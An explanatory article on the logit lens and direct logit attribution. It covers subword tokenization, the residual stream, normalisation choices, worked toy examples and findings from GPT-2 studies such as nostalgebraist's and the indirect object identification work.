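# The logit lens: reading a language model's intermediate states, and what subword tokens hide

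## How a language model turns word pieces into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software uses the model to write by running it repeatedly and appending one item each time. Between input and output, the network computes dozens of intermediate vectors for each item of text. These vectors are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning. The logit lens interprets them by applying the model's last step early, which turns each vector into a ranked list of vocabulary items. Many of these items are pieces of words, such as "Har" or "vard", so a vector that encodes a whole word may not match any single item.

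### Building a vocabulary by merging

The items in the vocabulary are called tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. A token that is only part of a word is called a fragment. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most current models use a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer, according to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a study of how models handle text that has been split in unusual ways.

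BPE began in 1994 as a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, too few to cover all the names, loanwords and compounds in real text. German alone can form any number of compounds like "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant). BPE lets a system build a word that was not in its training data from smaller units in its vocabulary.

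The algorithm starts by splitting every word in a body of text into characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols within each word, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, which is added to the number of starting symbols to give the final vocabulary size.

Sennrich and colleagues' sample program runs ten merges on a dictionary of four words: "low", which occurs 5 times, "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The letters "e" and "s" are adjacent nine times, so the first merge creates "es". The next two create "est" and then "est" with the end mark. The following five create "lo", "low", "ne", "new" and the whole of "newest". The ninth joins "low" to its end mark, and the tenth creates "wi". After ten merges, the two most common words are single symbols, while "widest" is still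 in three pieces ("wi", "d" and "est" with the end mark) and "lower" is in four ("low", "e", "r" and the end mark). The vocabulary has grown from 11 symbols to 21.

Real tokenizers do the same with far more text and tens of thousands of merges. Frequent words are merged into single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces that depend on the counts. The tokenizer splits new text into the starting symbols and applies the learned merges in their original order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. Other token sequences could spell the same text, such as a space followed by "cat" instead of " cat", but the tokenizer never produces them.

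GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Hugging Face's widely used version of its tokenizer, shown in *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2*, starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, so merging produced nearly all of the 50,257 tokens. Starting from bytes also lets the tokenizer encode any input. For the post *bpe blues*, nostalgebraist, the blogger who devised the logit lens, typed the nonsense string "hgsdfahsf" into the GPT-2 tokenizer and got five tokens: "h", "gs", "df", "ah" and "sf".

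Because merges depend only on frequency, tokenizers often split words in places that don't match their meaningful parts. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. Its tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling" rather than "patrol" and "-ing". It splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", cutting through both "north" and "east". A larger vocabulary can hold more whole words, and Meta went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3, but no finite list can hold every word.

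We will use "Harvard", split into "Har" and "vard", as an illustration. BPE makes splits like this, but a given tokenizer may well store such a common name whole, at least in one of its forms.

### Spaces and capitals

A word has several forms because BPE tokenizers of this kind usually attach a space to the word after it. This saves tokens, as most words in running text follow a space. It also means that " Example" and "Example" are different strings, and in GPT-2's vocabulary they are items 17934 and 16281, no more alike in number than any other two. A capital letter has the same effect. The merges for each form depend on how often that exact form occurred, so the forms need not split alike. *bpe blues* gives the case of "farther":

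| Where it occurs | Form | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a sentence | " farther" | " farther" |
| Start of a sentence, after a space | " Farther" | " F", "art", "her" |
| Start of a paragraph | "Farther" | "F", "art", "her" |
| Lower case, no space before it | "farther" | "f", "art", "her" |

Names take fewer tokens when they are capitalized. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama-2-7b uses two tokens for "Hawaii" and four for "hawaii".

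Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted how common this is in cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI published in 2022. They found 5,178 words for which a leading space determines whether the word is one token or several. For example, " together" is one token, but "together" without the space is split into "to" and "gether". Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 771 words, it has all six forms (lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space).

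Each of these entries has its own vector, which training adjusts using only that entry's occurrences. The model has to learn from data that "the", " the" and "The" are the same word. It mostly does, but having to learn this may make its predictions worse. Land and Meister trained small models (298 million parameters) on a tokenizer that marks word boundaries explicitly, so that a whole word has the same form with or without a space before it. Prediction improved in English and Russian, by less than 2 percent in every case, and did not change measurably in Korean. The duplicates also mean that one word can take up several places in a ranked list of tokens.

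### The residual stream

After tokenization, the model handles only tokens. Suppose the text is "She studied at Harvard", split into the tokens "She", " studied", " at", " Har" and "vard". Because "Harvard" is in mid-sentence, its first fragment includes the preceding space. This section uses the third position, " at", to show what happens inside the model.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token. The row for " at" becomes the vector at position 3. In the largest GPT-2, known as GPT-2 1558M for its 1,558 million parameters, a row has 1,600 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, which gives the vector h_0.

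The vector then passes through the layers, of which GPT-2 1558M has 48. Each layer computes an output of 1,600 numbers and adds it to the vector. It computes this output from the vector itself and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors at earlier positions. Later positions have no influence, so at " at" the model has only "She studied at" to go on. If f_1 is the output of the first layer, f_2 that of the second and so on up to the last layer L, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

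h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Layers only add to the sum, so a layer can cancel something already there only by adding its negative. All states have the same width, so a state from any layer could be passed to the operations that follow the last layer.

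### From the last state to a probability

Three operations turn h_L into a prediction. The first is the final normalisation, which brings the state to a standard scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm: subtract from each of the 1,600 numbers their mean, divide by their standard deviation, then multiply each number by a learned gain and add a learned bias. In symbols, with the products taken number by number:

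norm(h) = gain × (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + bias

Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. With either method, the result depends on the proportions among the numbers in the state, so doubling every number makes practically no difference.

Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 1558M it has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. To score a token, the model multiplies its row with the normalised state, number by number, and adds up the products. The resulting score is the token's logit:

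logit(token) = (row of W_U for that token) · norm(h_L)

A token's logit is high when the normalised state points in the direction of that token's row, and higher still when the row is long. The 50,257 rows have only 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a change that raises one token's logit will generally shift many others too.

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

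p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

With only three tokens and logits of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is five points higher is about 150 times as probable. The softmax also preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit is always the most probable.

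GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding tokens at the input and unembedding them at the output, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post in which nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, calls this matrix W and writes the output step as multiplication by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). Each token has the same 1,600 numbers in either layout. Sharing the matrix saves about 80 million parameters, or some 5 percent of the model. It also gives each token's vector two uses. At the input, the vector for " at" represents the token just read; as a row of W_U, it is the direction in which the final state must point for " at" to come next. Other models learn two separate matrices, so a token's input vector and output row need not resemble each other.

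### One token ahead, and only one

During training the model sees real text, and at each position the training procedure compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Every position in the text supplies such a comparison, with the targets shifted by one:

| Position | Input token | Target for the final state |
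|---|---|---|
| 1 | "She" | " studied" |
| 2 | " studied" | " at" |
| 3 | " at" | " Har" |
| 4 | " Har" | "vard" |

The state at position i is therefore trained to predict token i+1. At position 3, the vector starts as the embedding of " at" and should end up pointing towards the row for " Har". Somewhere in the 48 layers, it has to change from representing the current token to predicting the next one, and readers who forget this can easily misread an intermediate state. Later positions also use the intermediate states at position 3 through attention, so those states can contain information irrelevant to predicting " Har". But training scores the final state at position 3 only on how well it predicts the next token.

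"Harvard", then, is at no point the target. If the tokenizer splits the word, W_U has a row for " Har" and a row for "vard" and none for the two together, and the model can produce the name only in two steps:

p("Harvard" after "She studied at") = p(" Har" after "She studied at") × p("vard" after "She studied at Har")

The two factors come from two different positions and, when the model is generating text, from two successive runs. Similarly, GPT-2 makes three separate predictions to open a sentence with "Farther", first " F", then "art", then "her". Predicting " F" is narrower than predicting a word that begins with F, because it rules out " For", which is a token of its own.

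The same goes for names and set phrases of several words. "Neil Young" and "break a leg", two examples from Feucht and colleagues, each have a meaning that their separate tokens do not supply, and neither has a row in W_U. The model's early layers combine the fragments of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines this process by artificially splitting words like "table" into " ta" and "ble". The model may therefore hold a single representation of a name or set phrase too, but W_U can score that representation only against single tokens.

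## The logit lens defined, and what it showed in GPT-2

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist first tried on GPT-2, is the model's own output step applied to a state from an earlier layer:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the state after layer l at one position, and norm is the final normalisation. The formula gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the readout is the list of tokens sorted by probability. The method needs no training, because the normalisation and the matrix are already part of the model. For GPT-2 1558M it gives 48 readouts at each position, one per layer, or 49 with the starting vector h_0.

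### Crossing out the later layers

The last state is h_l plus everything the later layers add, so the model's real prediction is

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l + f_(l+1) + … + f_L))

Deleting the f terms turns this into the lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the method by setting all later updates to zero. The lens therefore shows which token the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a browser tool that lets non-experts use the lens, describe its output in *PatchLens* as what the model would predict if it had to make its prediction at that layer.

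At the last layer, the lens returns the model's real prediction because there are no later layers to delete. Readouts from earlier layers aren't guaranteed to match that prediction, since training scores only the last state. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and uses only those from the last ten layers. Deleting the later layers also removes any information their attention would have brought in from earlier positions. If information about "studied" first reaches the position of " at" in layer 30, a readout from layer 20 doesn't include it.

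The derivation works only if the residual stream is a plain sum. GPT-2 and most later language models have a "pre-LN" design, in which each layer normalises a copy of the state and leaves the stream itself unchanged. A "post-LN" model normalises the stream after every addition, so deleting the later additions leaves the later normalisations in place. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to Leela, a post-LN chess-playing network, by setting the later layers' outputs to zero but keeping their normalisations.

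### A model with three tokens

A model small enough to compute by hand shows how a readout can change from layer to layer. It has three tokens, two layers, states of two numbers and no normalisation. The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "Har", (0, 2) for "Yale" and (1, 1) for "the". After the words "She studied at", the state starts as h_0 = (0.5, 0.5). Layer 1 adds (0, 1) and layer 2 adds (2, 0). After layer 1, for example, the state is h_1 = (0.5, 1.5), so the logit of "Har" is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 1.

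| State | Logits of Har, Yale, the | Probabilities of Har, Yale, the |
|---|---|---|
| h_0 = (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| h_1 = (0.5, 1.5) | 1, 3, 2 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| h_2 = (2.5, 1.5) | 5, 3, 4 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |

The readout starts out uniform, then gives "Yale" a probability of 0.67, then gives "Har" a probability of 0.67. You can't tell from the output alone that "Yale" was ever ranked first.

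The logit of "Yale" is 3 both before and after layer 2. Its probability fell only because the logit of "Har" rose by four and that of "the" rose by two, so the drop doesn't mean that layer 2 suppressed "Yale". The token "the" comes second in both readouts, although neither layer specifically promoted it. Its row lies halfway between the other two, so its logit is always the average of theirs. In a real vocabulary too, tokens with similar rows get similar logits, and some tokens may appear in a readout only because their rows resemble that of a token a layer did promote.

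### With and without normalisation

Papers that use the lens don't all compute the same thing, because they treat normalisation differently. Belrose and colleagues apply the model's final LayerNorm. *interpreting GPT* plots layer outputs after layer normalisation but before its learned gain and bias. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, uses the normalisation of the layer it is reading. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University omit normalisation and give softmax(W_U · h).

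Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, also define the lens without normalisation. They write that they follow nostalgebraist in taking the state before layer normalisation, but nostalgebraist's note describes using the state after normalisation.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) folds the linear parts of the final normalisation, the gain and the subtraction of the mean, into the rows of W_U. The remaining steps are to divide by the scale of the state and add a constant for each token, which comes from the bias.

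The division has the mildest effect, because it scales all of a state's logits by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not their ranking. With RMSNorm and no gain, "Yale" would lead at layer 1 of the toy model with 0.63 instead of 0.67, and "Har" would win at layer 2 with 0.50 instead of 0.67. Without normalisation, the probabilities also depend on the state's length. Doubling h_2 would raise "Har" from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the state's direction. This is a concern for studies that compare probabilities across layers. Trinley and colleagues, for example, add up the probabilities of a word's synonyms in each of 13 languages and apply a threshold of 0.1, so whether a word passes may depend on the state's length.

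The gain can change the ranking because it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. Suppose the toy model had a gain of (4, 1). At layer 1 the first number would grow from 0.5 to 2 and the logit of "Har" from 1 to 4, ahead of "Yale" at 3. A lens that left out the gain would still put "Yale" first. Subtracting the mean can also reorder tokens, but only if their rows have different sums. In the toy model every row sums to 2, so the order stays the same. The bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit at every layer and position, which favors some tokens in every readout.

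The lens agrees with the model at the last layer only if it uses the full final normalisation, which is a good reason to treat that version as the standard definition. Training fits the gain in a layer's own normalisation to that layer's computations, not for use with the unembedding matrix W_U.

Models can apparently work without normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. Applying the logit lens to their versions doesn't require choosing a normalisation, but applying it to the ordinary GPT-2 still does, because training fitted its W_U to normalised states.

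### Three ways to plot GPT-2's states

For the main example in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and plotted two consecutive stretches of ten tokens. Each plot is a grid with the input tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Each cell contains the top token of one readout, and its colour shows that token's logit. To keep the plots readable, nostalgebraist showed only every other layer. This grid is still the usual way to present the lens, though many versions colour the cells by probability or rank instead.

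The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers usually gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates that the last layers refined, although some positions skipped one of these phases. The top tokens in the intermediate readouts were "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an", and "000" after "We train GPT-3". In a tidier example from the Bau Lab's notes, the top token after "Miles Davis plays the" starts as "thing", which is already a noun, as the sentence requires, and then changes to "jazz", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

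The grid shows only the top token out of 50,257 at each layer, so a token can rank second for twenty layers without appearing in it. The second kind of plot therefore shows how the model's final top token ranked at every earlier layer. In most cases this token was already near the top by the middle of the network, even where another token ranked above it.

A rank plot tracks the token that the model finally ranks first, whether or not it is correct. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in the intermediate readouts and a comma in the final one, while the real text continues with "billion". The plot for this position therefore tracks the comma.

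A third kind compares whole distributions by means of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(final || layer) = sum over all tokens of p_final × log(p_final / p_layer)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the layer's readout gives very little probability to tokens that have high probability in the final prediction. In GPT-2 it fell fairly smoothly from the first layer to the last, and Belrose and colleagues describe the convergence as roughly monotonic.

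The smooth approach is a finding about GPT-2, not a consequence of how the lens is defined. In the toy model, "Har" starts in a three-way tie for first place, drops to third and then wins. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, rises from 0.27 to 1.15 and then falls to 0. The post supports the GPT-2 finding with plots of a few passages and gives no averages over a large body of text. The finding also doesn't carry over to every model. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the plain lens gives little useful information on the GPT-Neo family.

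### A readout that ends a word

The GPT-3 abstract contains the phrase "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model", and the tokenizer splits "autoregressive" after "aut". At that position, "oreceptor" ranked first in some intermediate readouts, and the correct "oregressive" ranked first in later ones.

Together with the input token before it, "oreceptor" forms "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term for a receptor that responds to the cell's own chemical signal. So the leading candidate at this layer completed a real technical word, though the wrong one. In a list of top tokens shown without the input, "oreceptor" would look like more nonsense of the "Garland" kind.

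The state may have encoded something about autoreceptors, or only that "oreceptor" commonly follows "aut". W_U has no row for the whole word, so the lens would print the same fragment in both cases.

Fragments cause the same trouble at the start of a word. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one of whom wanted to see whether gender stereotypes appear in intermediate layers. The student's prompt was a list of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the lens works best on prompts whose continuation is a single predictable token.

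### Why an intermediate state makes sense to W_U

It isn't obvious that this should work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one can imagine a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotation would lose no information, and later layers could compensate for it, but the intermediate states would no longer line up with the rows of W_U. Murphy and Brostow state more generally that any invertible change of coordinates at one layer leaves the model's function unchanged, provided the following layers incorporate the inverse.

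The toy model gives exactly the same output if layer 1 adds (1, −1) instead of (0, 1) and layer 2 adds (1, 2) instead of (2, 0). The state now goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5), which is the old h_1 rotated by 90 degrees, and then to (2.5, 1.5) as before. But at layer 1 the lens now gives "Har" a probability of 0.87, whereas before it gave "Yale" 0.67. In both readouts one token has a high probability, and neither readout looks like an error, so plausible tokens at a middle layer don't prove that the layer uses the same coordinates as the final one.

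According to *interpreting GPT*, two features of ordinary models make such rotations unlikely. The first is the residual connection. Each layer computes x + f(x), so it can leave the state unchanged by setting f to zero. To rotate the state, the layer must add the difference between the old vector and the rotated one, for every vector it might receive. The coordinates therefore tend to stay the same from layer to layer unless there is some reason to switch.

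The second is weight decay, a common training rule that repeatedly shrinks the model's weights and is nearly equivalent to penalizing the sum of their squares. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the penalty than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A change of size 1 in one layer adds 1, while four changes of a quarter each add 4 × 1/16, or 0.25. Training should therefore favour models that turn input into output gradually over many layers. If all the small steps use the same coordinates, a state two thirds of the way through should look roughly like the last state.

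This explanation was plausible in 2020, but no measurements supported it. Belrose and colleagues later supplied some, using an argument that Jastrzębski and colleagues had made about image classifiers in 2017. The argument concerns loss(h), the penalty on a prediction that the output step makes directly from state h. To a first approximation, a layer that adds f to the state changes this loss by the product of f and the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Because training lowers the loss at the end of the network, it should favour layers whose outputs point against the gradient.

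They checked this on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of text. The cosine between a layer's output and the gradient is negative if the output lowers the loss. It was negative at least 95 percent of the time in every layer, though its size never exceeded 0.05. Random vectors with as many dimensions had cosines much closer to zero, with only 5 percent of the pairs they drew below −0.0006. So the layers do improve an early prediction step by step. But even at a cosine of −0.05, only a twentieth of the output's length lies along the gradient, and the rest has no first-order effect on this loss. The lens is good for studying the part along the gradient, but it may miss much of what the rest is for.

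In another experiment they removed the layers of the same model one at a time, letting the state pass through unchanged. Removing the first layer seriously damaged prediction, but removing any other layer had a barely perceptible effect. This fits the picture that neighbouring layers share coordinates and make small corrections. It is weaker support for the lens than it may seem, because a readout from layer 10 of this model removes 22 layers at once.

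### What happens to the input token

If the state changes little by little, the early layers should resemble the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the lens applied to the starting vector h_0 returns the input token with a probability close to 1. At the last layer, it returns the predicted next token. Nostalgebraist expected a gradual shift between the two, with readouts resembling the input in early layers and the output in late layers, and a switch somewhere in the middle.

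In the plots, the readout after the first layer was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by KL(final || layer), and it then approached the final prediction smoothly. The input token almost never ranked first again. The post's first version concluded that GPT-2 discards the input immediately and works "in predictive space" afterward, refining one set of predicted tokens into another.

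Nostalgebraist also considered that an early state might represent "plasma" by the words that typically follow it, which would preserve the gradual picture. But each layer has its own weights and would have to learn this correspondence separately. The earliest readouts would also have to look like naive guesses at the next word. They often do, but just as often they are implausible words such as "Garland".

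GPT-2 can copy a rare word from its input, which it could not do if it had discarded that input. Nostalgebraist tested this copying on two sentences. The first notes that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and the second starts with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" next, but the token reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers and ranked far down for most of the network. In a second test, on text that repeats itself, the repetition showed up only in the upper half of the layers, even after several rounds.

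So the information about "plasma" was somewhere in the network all along, in a form that the lens did not rank first. Nostalgebraist had anticipated this, cautioning that the method is a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information from the states, which probably contain more than scores over tokens can express. Lincroft and colleagues add that the reverse can also happen, when later layers overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

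Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, then found a flaw in the argument that the model discards its input. KL divergence is not a distance, because it isn't symmetric and two distributions can each be close to a third while being far from each other. Suppose A gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and B gives them 0.5 each. KL(A || B) is 0.69, but KL(B || A) is 2.76, because A gives almost no probability to a token that has probability 0.5 under B. The readout of h_0 is an extreme case of A. It puts nearly all the probability on the input token, so its divergence from any final prediction of a different token is very large. That divergence is bound to drop sharply as soon as a layer spreads the probability out, so part of the sudden jump came from the choice of measure.

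Nostalgebraist added plots that compare each layer with the input, KL(input || layer), and show the rank of the input token. The plots still showed a quick change after h_0, but the divergence stayed below 30 everywhere, far below the peak in the original comparison. The input token typically fell to a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The input had seemed to vanish because a grid of top tokens can't show the difference between rank 500 and rank 40,000. Belrose and colleagues found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returns the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers.

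How well a token survived depended on its context. The first three commas in the GPT-3 passage had very different trajectories. The first "plasma", where the word is the model's input rather than its prediction, kept a strikingly high rank. Attention at the second "say" can draw on that position, which plausibly explains the late recovery. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens in particular, so that later positions can copy them. But "GPT", which is split into the tokens "G" and "PT", was a counterexample in the same plots. Neither token was well preserved at the word's first appearance in the passage, where there was no earlier copy to use.

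## Direct logit attribution and its relation to the lens

The lens showed at which layers "plasma" rose to the top of GPT-2's readout. It didn't show which parts of the model raised the token, because each layer has many parts working side by side, and the readout combines their outputs with everything added before. Direct logit attribution splits a token's final logit into the amounts that each part of the model added directly.

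The method works because the last state is a plain sum. Leaving out normalisation for now, the logit of a token is its row of W_U multiplied with that sum. Multiplying each term first and adding up the products gives the same number:

logit(token) = row · h_0 + row · f_1 + row · f_2 + … + row · f_L

Each product on the right is the contribution of one component. In the toy model, the final logit for "Har" is 5. The starting vector contributes 1, layer 1 contributes 0 and layer 2 contributes 4.

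A contribution to a single logit can mislead, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Researchers therefore usually attribute the difference between two tokens' logits, such as those of the right answer and a plausible wrong one. For "Har" minus "Yale", we take the dot product of each term with the difference between the two tokens' rows, (2, −2). The contributions are 0 for h_0, −2 for layer 1 and +4 for layer 2. They add up to a logit difference of 2, which makes "Har" about 7.4 times as probable as "Yale".

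In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) describe why differences are convenient. A token's log-probability includes the softmax's sum over the whole vocabulary, which does not split into contributions from the model's components. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels that sum and leaves the difference between their logits.

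*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a different baseline, subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. In the toy model, layer 2 adds 4 to "Har", 0 to "Yale" and 2 to "the", an average of 2. Relative to that average, the layer contributes +2 to "Har" and −2 to "Yale", although it leaves the raw logit of "Yale" unchanged. Whether a layer "suppressed" a token can therefore depend on the baseline.

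### Totals and steps

The lens applies the same multiplication to a partial sum. At layer 1 of the toy model, it multiplies h_0 + f_1 by (2, −2) and gets 0 − 2 = −2. At layer 2, it gets 0 − 2 + 4 = 2. The lens thus gives the running total of the contributions (0, −2, 2), while attribution gives the change from each total to the next.

Normalisation complicates this. With RMSNorm, the model divides the last state by its root mean square, rms(h_L), so the logit becomes

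logit(token) = [row · (gain × h_0) + row · (gain × f_1) + … + row · (gain × f_L)] / rms(h_L)

The gain is easy to handle because it multiplies every term by the same fixed numbers. The scale rms(h_L) is harder because it depends on all the terms at once. The usual solution, which McGrath and colleagues use, is to run the model, record the scale of the last state and treat it as a constant. The logit is then again a sum with one term per component. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, which can be done to each term separately, and adds a bias, which becomes one extra term that is the same for every input.

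The lens, however, divides each state by its own scale. If we add an RMSNorm without a gain to the toy model, its three states have scales of 0.5, 1.12 and 2.06. The table gives the results for "Har" minus "Yale".

| Term | Contribution without normalisation | Running total | Contribution at the final scale | Running total at the final scale | Lens, each state at its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
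| h_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | −2 | −2 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −1.79 |
| Layer 2 | +4 | 2 | +1.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Both methods end at 0.97, but the step at layer 2 is 2.76 in the lens and 1.94 in the attribution. The change in the lens value at each layer equals that layer's attribution only when every state is divided by the same frozen scale.

The extra 0.82 comes from the earlier terms. When layer 2 makes the state longer, normalisation shrinks what was already there, including layer 1's push towards "Yale". Chlenski and colleagues split the effect of any change to a state in this way, into a direct part measured at the old scale and an indirect part due to the new scale. The indirect part can arise even if the change has nothing to do with either token. Suppose a layer added (1, 1) to h_1. Its contribution to "Har" minus "Yale" would be 0, yet the lens would move from −1.79 to −0.97,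 so the layer would appear to have pushed against "Yale".

Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts, compared the resulting final states, and found small indirect effects. But two final states may have similar scales even when two layers of the same run do not, so a jump in lens scores between layers is a poor estimate of what the later layer contributed. Rankings are safer because they don't depend on the scale. Under RMSNorm, the lens ranks tokens exactly as the running totals of attribution would. A LayerNorm bias can make the two rankings differ, but only because it doesn't shrink along with the state.

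Freezing the scale makes the contributions add up, but they no longer give the exact effect of deleting each component. Without layer 1, the toy model's last state would be (2.5, 0.5), and normalising it afresh would give a difference of 2.22. The effect of layer 1 is then −1.25, compared with −0.97 under the frozen scale. The same calculation gives −0.29 for h_0 and 2.76 for layer 2. These three effects sum to 1.22, but the model's actual difference is 0.97.

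### From layers to attention heads

Besides attention, each layer of GPT-2 contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Attention consists of several heads, each with its own weights for choosing which positions to read and what to copy from them.

The transformer is usually described as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the outputs. Each head therefore adds a separate term to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its last state is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the starting vector, apart from some constant biases.

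Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLPs and expanded their computation into a sum of paths from input token to logits. The shortest path goes straight from the embedding to W_U. It depends only on the current token, so it can at best predict which token tends to follow, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path goes through one or more heads. For a single head, multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's weights and W_U gives a table of how much attending to any token raises the logit of any other.

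Direct logit attribution is the counterpart, for a particular prompt, of multiplying out weights. It multiplies the vector that a head produced on that prompt by W_U. Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations on the grounds that it can be merged into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", and direct logit attribution freezes that scaling.

Names for the two techniques vary. McGrath and colleagues, for example, use the term "logit lens" for unembedding the output of a single layer.

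### Mary or John

The best-known application to attention heads is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The prompts were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, all of them single tokens.

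Over more than 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of prompts, and its mean probability was 49 percent. The logit difference compares only the two names, not other tokens such as "the" or "a". That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model on this task.

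To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along the direct path to the logits, so that the change did not affect other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

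Path patching measures nearly the same thing as direct logit attribution, though it lets later MLPs respond to the change. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the heads' outputs by W_U as supporting evidence for what the heads do. The three helpful heads had an average attention of 0.59 to "Mary". The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's row of W_U, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

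They also checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the state at a name's position after the first MLP and computed what each head would output if it attended only to that position. After they applied the final normalisation and W_U to this output, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two harmful heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but write the opposite vector. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the prediction less confident, which limits the loss when the model is wrong.

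They did not resolve the normalisation problem. In a footnote, they concede that their products with W_U leave out the final layer norm and so are not properly scaled. The corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar correlations. The uncorrected products are probably good enough for their purpose, since they wanted to know whether a head writes towards a name, not exactly how much.

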